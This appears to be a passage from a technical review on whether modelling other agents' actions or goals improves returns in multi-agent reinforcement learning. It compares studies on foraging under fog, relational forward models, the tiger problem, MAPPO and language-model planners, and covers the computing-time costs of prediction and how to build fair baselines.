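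Agents that can read each other's code don't need to infer policies from behaviour. In the same paper, a large language model writes each agent's policy as a program and revises it against the opponent's current program, which stays fixed during the revision. The regress returns if each program analyses the other while running, but mathematical logic resolves some cases. For example, a program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other.

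An agent can also model how its peer learns instead of what the peer will do next. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, 2018) describes Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which chooses policy updates that steer the peer's next update in the agent's favour. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, copying each other's last move, instead of mutual defection. Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate without a model of the peer's learning rule.

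## When prediction raises returns, and what it costs

An agent with an explicit model has to run its predictor before every action and keep training it. This extra computation is justified if the agent ends up with a higher return or reaches the same return sooner. In October 2026, Petran and Edelkamp published a detailed test of when this happens, using the foraging game under fog mentioned earlier.

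### Foraging under fog

Two players compete for food on an 11×11 grid. Each piece is worth 1, or 0.5 to each player if both arrive at once. A player sees only the cells within a fixed radius (2 in thick fog, 5 in thin fog) and cannot see through walls. The dense map has five pieces of food close together in the middle, and the sparse map has seven scattered behind walls. Both maps are symmetrical, so two equally good players should collect 2.5 each on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse one.

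Both learners were deep Q-networks (DQN) of the same size, but one also received the predicted map of the opponent's destination. A transformer computed the map from up to 50 of the learner's past observations. To create the transformer's training labels, a program worked backwards through each finished episode and labelled every step with the food that the opponent went on to reach. The training opponent was a script called Greedy, which heads for the nearest place where it estimates there is food and turns away if it estimates that the learner is closer.

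Petran and Edelkamp also varied how far back a reward's effect spreads in one update. The ordinary Q-learning update covers one step, so the effect of finding food spreads only slowly to the moves that led there. A three-step update adds up three real rewards before relying on an estimate. They ran each configuration three times, with a different random seed each time.

With one-step updates, plain DQN trained badly in three of the four combinations of map and fog. On the sparse map, one thick-fog run collapsed, and all three thin-fog runs ended at 37–46% of the 3.5 that an equal player gets. On the dense map in thick fog, the runs ended at 47–68% of an equal player's 2.5. The agent with the prediction never collapsed, and its worst run on the dense map reached 2.03, or 81% of 2.5.

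The results come from only three seeds, but plain DQN's failures recurred across maps and are hard to attribute to chance. Three-step updates, which need almost no extra computation, reduced these failures. With them, plain DQN reached 77–88% of an equal player's share on the sparse map, compared with 95–99.9% for the agent with the prediction. On the dense map, both finished near 100%.

### Blanking the prediction

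A predictor can help an agent by making training steadier or by supplying useful information during play. To separate these effects, Petran and Edelkamp replaced the predicted map with zeros after training and let the agent keep playing. Any remaining lead over plain DQN cannot come from information in the prediction during play.

The table shows average food collected against Greedy, and the lead over plain DQN in the same runs.

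| Map and fog | Updates | With map | Map blanked | Lead with map | Lead when blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, thick | three-step | 3.33 | 2.23 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Sparse, thin | three-step | 3.50 | 3.02 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Sparse, thick | one-step | 2.86 | 2.43 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Sparse, thin | one-step | 3.17 | 2.50 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Dense, thick | one-step | 2.18 | 2.13 | +0.57 | +0.53 |

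Where plain DQN trained well, blanking the map removed the predictor's lead, so the lead came from the information in the map. Where training was hard, much of the lead remained after blanking, and on the dense map nearly all of it did. There the predictor helped mostly by making training steadier. The third row excludes the run in which plain DQN collapsed, so it understates the lead.

Blanking the map exaggerates the value of its information, because the network never received an empty map in training. In the first row, the blanked agent did worse than plain DQN, which never had a map. The agent lost 1.10 when its map was blanked, but its advantage over plain DQN had been only 0.64. The remaining 0.46 reflects its dependence on an input that had suddenly disappeared.

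Better memory or pretraining, rather than prediction, might explain the steadier training. The transformer summarised past observations that plain DQN did not see, and its pretraining gave it a head start. A DQN with a recurrent network and the same transformer trained only on reward would have been useful controls, but the study has neither. Petran and Edelkamp say that they did not isolate the cause.

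Another test suggests that the baseline lacked information. In some runs, both agents also received a belief map, a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were. On the sparse map, this cut the average lead over plain DQN from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog and from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog, partly because the agent with the prediction did somewhat worse with the belief map. But in thin fog plain DQN also rose from 68% to 84% of an equal player's share, so an estimate of the opponent's position gave much of the benefit of a predicted destination.

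### Opponents whose goals are hidden

Petran and Edelkamp then tested the trained agents against two scripts that the Q-networks had not encountered in training. The first, Simple, picks a random piece of food and heads for it until it is gone. With three-step updates on the sparse map, the agent with the prediction led plain DQN by 0.31 in thick fog and 0.52 in thin fog, though in thick fog the spread between seeds was as large as the lead itself. The predictor had seen Simple in its pretraining, so this tests whether the Q-network's policy transfers to a new opponent, but not whether the predictor does.

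The second script is a tracker that sees the whole board, races to the food nearest the learner and waits there. Against it the lead was only 0.12 in thick fog and 0.02 in thin fog, less than the variation between seeds. Petran and Edelkamp explain this by the opponents' goals. A forager heads for a place that fog hides from the learner, whereas the tracker targets the learner, which already knows its own position. The prediction was still slightly useful in thick fog, where blanking it lowered the return by about 0.4, perhaps because it showed where the tracker was coming from.

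This limits how far the result extends to competitive games, since an opponent that learns will often react to the agent. The method also needs a finite list of places the opponent might be heading for. According to *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 method called Self Other-Modeling and its successors also assume that agents pursue goals from a fixed list.

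Food density and fog also affected how much the prediction helped. On the dense map, a player who lost a race could turn to other food nearby, so knowing the opponent's target was worth little. Where plain DQN trained successfully on that map, the prediction added at most 0.13 against the two foraging scripts. The well-trained agent relied on its map more in thick fog, but the largest lead in the study, 1.50, came in thin fog with one-step updates, because the agent with the prediction benefited from the better view and plain DQN did not.

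### What a perfect prediction would be worth

Before building a predictor, researchers can estimate the most that prediction could contribute by giving the agent its peer's true next action. Two older student theses used this test, with opposite results.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Forward Models* (Höpner, 2020) used a method that Tacchetti and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. A relational forward model is a neural network that represents each agent and object as a node in a graph, passes information between the nodes and outputs probabilities for each peer's next action. The learner receives these probabilities as an extra layer of its grid observation, placed on the cells where the peer might land.

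In Höpner's first game, a learner and a pre-trained peer that no longer learned had to cover two tiles on a 6×6 grid. The learner received either no prediction, the relational model's prediction, a prediction from counts of the peer's past actions, or the peer's true action probabilities. All four versions needed about the same number of steps, even though the relational and count-based models soon predicted about 80% of actions correctly. High accuracy was easy to reach because always guessing "stay" was right 88% of the time once the agents had settled on their tiles.

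Höpner suggests that the agents did not need to anticipate each other because each went to the nearest tile and switched to the other if the first was taken. In their analysis of Overcooked, Lauffer and colleagues similarly argue that agents need little advance knowledge when they can see their partners and adjust. Tacchetti and colleagues had reported that learners without the model needed twice as many steps in this game, but they trained the learners' peers in a larger population, which may have made the peers' behaviour more useful to predict.

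Lenferink (2022), in *Modelling Agents with Variational Autoencoders in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found the opposite in the tiger problem. Two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. Both receive the same reward:

- 20 if they open the treasure door together and −50 if they open the tiger's door together
- −100 if they open different doors
- 9 if one listens while the other finds the treasure, and −101 if one listens while the other finds the tiger
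- −2 if both listen

In one experiment the peer always opened a door. In each episode it followed one of two fixed rules, opening either the door away from the sound it heard or the door the sound came from. The positions reset at random after each opening, and the new sound gave no information about where the tiger was. The two agents heard the same sound 80% of the time.

The agent's average reward per step rises with what it knows about the peer. If it knows neither the peer's rule nor its next action, listening is best, earning −46 against −57.5 for opening a door. If it knows the rule, it can apply the rule to its own sound and pick the same door as the peer 80% of the time, which earns 0.8 × (−15) + 0.2 × (−100) = −32. If it knows the peer's next action, it always matches that action and earns −15.

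The trained agents behaved accordingly. The plain agent converged to the return of always listening. The agent given a label for the peer's rule approached the return of applying that rule, and the agent given the peer's true next action matched its peer. Learned predictions of the next action helped, but less than the true action, which the agent cannot always predict because the peer acts on a sound that the agent may have heard differently. A simple recurrent classifier did at least as well as a more elaborate variational autoencoder.

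These gains overstate the case for prediction because the plain agent saw only its history of sounds, from which it could learn nothing about the peer's rule. The predictor also saw past actions and rewards, so it could tell from a single reward of −100 that the doors differed. Lenferink tried giving the learner those inputs but dropped them because training was less stable.

### Peers that are learning

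Explicit modelling suits fixed peers because the agent model never goes out of date. *Integrating Agent Modelling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Santosh, 2024), an Edinburgh master's dissertation, instead tested teams whose agents all learned with MAPPO. Each agent had an encoder and a decoder much like LIAM's, with the decoder trained to reconstruct the other agents' actions, observations or rewards.

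Santosh first had the decoder predict actions, using the cross-entropy loss. Returns matched those of ordinary MAPPO in a small StarCraft-like battle and in foraging with a full view of the grid. They were lower in Spread, where agents cover landmarks, and in foraging with a short field of view. The lower foraging returns are surprising because hidden information should favour prediction. A likely reason is that the encoder read only the current observation, whereas LIAM's encoder read the whole history. The policy had a recurrent memory, so the predictor had less information than the policy it was meant to inform.

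Switching the loss from cross-entropy to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the prediction with the peer's full set of action probabilities, narrowed these gaps and closed the one in short-sighted foraging. On average, both losses update the predictor in the same direction. If the peer plays A with probability 0.7, the cross-entropy loss uses the label A in about 70% of samples and B in the rest, while the divergence uses 0.7 and 0.3 every time. The gain probably came from less noisy labels, which are available in a simulator but usually not from a real peer.

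Modelling raised returns in only one battle, MMM2, which mixes three types of unit. The gain was marginal, though results also varied less between runs. Santosh concludes that modelling is worthwhile in more complex games. That may be true, but a single marginal gain is weak evidence for it.

The best prediction target in Spread was the peers' actions and rewards combined, which slightly beat the baseline. Rewards alone did worst, and observations did worse than actions. The result for observations differs from LIAM's colour game, where the peer's observation contained a fact the agent needed. An embedding of 64 numbers did clearly worse than smaller ones.

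The action predictions got worse during training because the peers' policies kept changing, yet returns kept rising. Santosh takes this as a sign that imperfect models are still useful. But returns also rise during training for agents without a model, so the result is equally consistent with a policy that makes little use of its embedding.

### Accuracy and success in language-model planners

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direct link between prediction accuracy and success. Its agents were large language models that plan in text, with no reward training and no learning between tasks, so the study is indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. However, it varied information and prediction separately, which few studies do.

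A simulated human and a robot, both run by the same language model, shared household tasks such as carrying plates to the kitchen. Each saw only its own surroundings. The researchers varied whether the agents could see what the other was doing while they were in the same room, whether they pooled what they knew about objects, and whether each was told to predict the other's next action before choosing its own. They ran every combination once with four models on 1,000 tasks.

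Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The exception, a gain of 1.9 points for the weakest model, was within the margin of error. The losses persisted when the two Llama models tested could see the whole house.

For one model, DeepSeek V3.2, the loss shrank as its prediction accuracy rose. Accuracy is the share of predictions in which the robot got the type of the human's action right.

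| Shared information | Accuracy (%) | Success without prediction (%) | Success with prediction (%) | Loss (points) | Extra simulator steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 82.3 | 75.2 | 7.1 | 1,629 |
| Objects | 37.1 | 82.2 | 75.6 | 6.6 | 1,298 |
| Peer's state | 43.8 | 83.6 | 78.4 | 5.2 | 815 |
| Both | 49.0 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 2.4 | 757 |

Gemini followed this pattern only loosely, and the Llama models did not follow it at all. With full sharing, the larger Llama model was the most accurate predictor of the four, at 55.5%, but it lost 4.7 points, compared with 3.1 when its accuracy was 38.5%. Even DeepSeek's results do not show that higher accuracy caused the smaller loss, because the extra information could also have helped the agent plan in other ways.

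The accuracy figures are also inflated, because they count a prediction as correct if it matches what the peer is already doing. When Szlatincsán and colleagues counted only predictions of the next action, accuracy on action types fell by about a third, and the Llama models were wrong more than half the time even with a full view of the house.

They suggest that the agents commit too early to their predictions. An agent that wrongly expects its peer to fetch a plate may leave the plate where it is. In line with this, prediction reduced duplicated work in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so the agents gave way to each other more. The instruction to predict also lengthened the prompt and added a description of the peer's abilities, which may have affected planning.

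Unlike these planners, reward-trained agents can learn to give a useless prediction less weight. Petran and Edelkamp's Q-network, for example, learned to ignore the maps of an untrained predictor. In such agents, a bad prediction should waste computation more often than it lowers returns. A joint-action learner is more vulnerable to bad predictions because it weights its values directly by them.

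### Computing time

Most studies count how many environment steps an agent needs. This is the right measure when experience is hard to collect, as with real robots. In a fast simulator, the limit is usually computing time, and a method that needs fewer steps can still take longer to compute.

In Höpner's second game, two agents moved on a 16×16 grid. Each could collect apples alone for a reward of 5, or both could stand on the same stag to earn 10 each. One agent, the peer, was again trained beforehand and fixed. With a relational forward model, the other agent reached an average reward of 20 in about 3 million fewer steps than without one, but took up to 10 hours longer. One simulator step took about 2 milliseconds, while the relational model took 14 milliseconds to predict and another 50 to update.

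Whether a predictor saves time depends on how many steps it saves and how much it slows each one. Let *t* be the time per step without the predictor, *m* the extra time per step that it adds, and N and M the number of steps needed without and with it. The agent with the predictor finishes first if

M / N < t / (t + m)

In Höpner's timings, five steps of training took 0.322 seconds without the model and 0.627 seconds with it, so the model saves time only if it cuts the number of steps to less than about 51%. In the original study by Tacchetti and colleagues, it cut them from about 1 million to 600,000. At Höpner's speeds, training that agent would take about 17% longer with the model than without it.

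With a slower simulator, the saving in steps can outweigh the model's extra computing time. If each step took 0.4 seconds longer, five steps would take 2.322 seconds without the model and 2.627 seconds with it. With the same saving in steps, the agent with the model would then finish about 32% sooner.

Höpner's result has weak points. The second game used only two seeds, the peer showed no cooperation in hunting stags, and a faster implementation of the relational model may be possible. Counting the peer's actions for each recent history took under 2 milliseconds a step, but the results varied too much to show whether it saved any steps.

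The simple autoencoder in Santosh's dissertation took much less compute. A timed run in Spread took 72.3 seconds without a model, 90.5 with action prediction and 92.0 with all three targets. The last is 27% longer than the run without a model, an overhead Santosh calls minimal. To save time overall, the agent would have to reach the same return in under 79% of the steps, and in most of the games the model did not raise returns at all. In the time the agent with the model takes to train for 20 million steps, the plain agent could train for about 25 million. The overhead also grows with the number of peers, because the decoder has to reconstruct each of them. An agent that weights joint-action values also has to compute the sum over its peers' actions.

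Reporting of training time has not improved much since 2020. Petran and Edelkamp give a combined training time of about seven hours for their two agents, so it is not clear how much of that the transformer used.

### A fair comparison

In these studies, the agent with a predictor often also had more information, more data or a larger network than the agent without one. A fair comparison would hold these equal.

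The agent with the predictor and the baseline should receive the same history. If the predictor reads the last 50 observations, the baseline should too, through a recurrent network or a transformer. The same applies to past actions and rewards, even if they make the baseline harder to train. Papers should separately mention any labels that only a simulator can supply, such as the peer's true destination.

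Experience used to pretrain a predictor should count towards the total training data. Lenferink trained the predictors on 300,000 samples and then trained the agents for 25,000 or 50,000 steps. An agent without a predictor could have used those samples to learn its policy.

The best control for network size is the same agent with the same extra network, trained only on reward. If it does as well as the agent trained to predict, the gain came from the extra capacity or memory. Replacing a prediction with one from a different episode would be a better test than replacing it with zeros, because the swapped prediction resembles the network's usual input but contains no information about the current peer.

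Researchers often tune the new method and leave the baseline untuned. Santosh's three targets can be used alone or together in seven ways. If none of these helped and every result were equally noisy, the best of the seven would still beat a single run of the baseline seven times out of eight. The baseline should get as many attempts as the new method, and the best version of each should then be compared on fresh seeds. Matignon and colleagues' results in the penalty game show how much a baseline can gain from tuning.

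Papers should plot return against hours of computing time on the same hardware, as well as against steps. They should also report what fraction of each step's time the simulator takes, so that readers with a slower or faster simulator can work out which agent would finish first on theirs.
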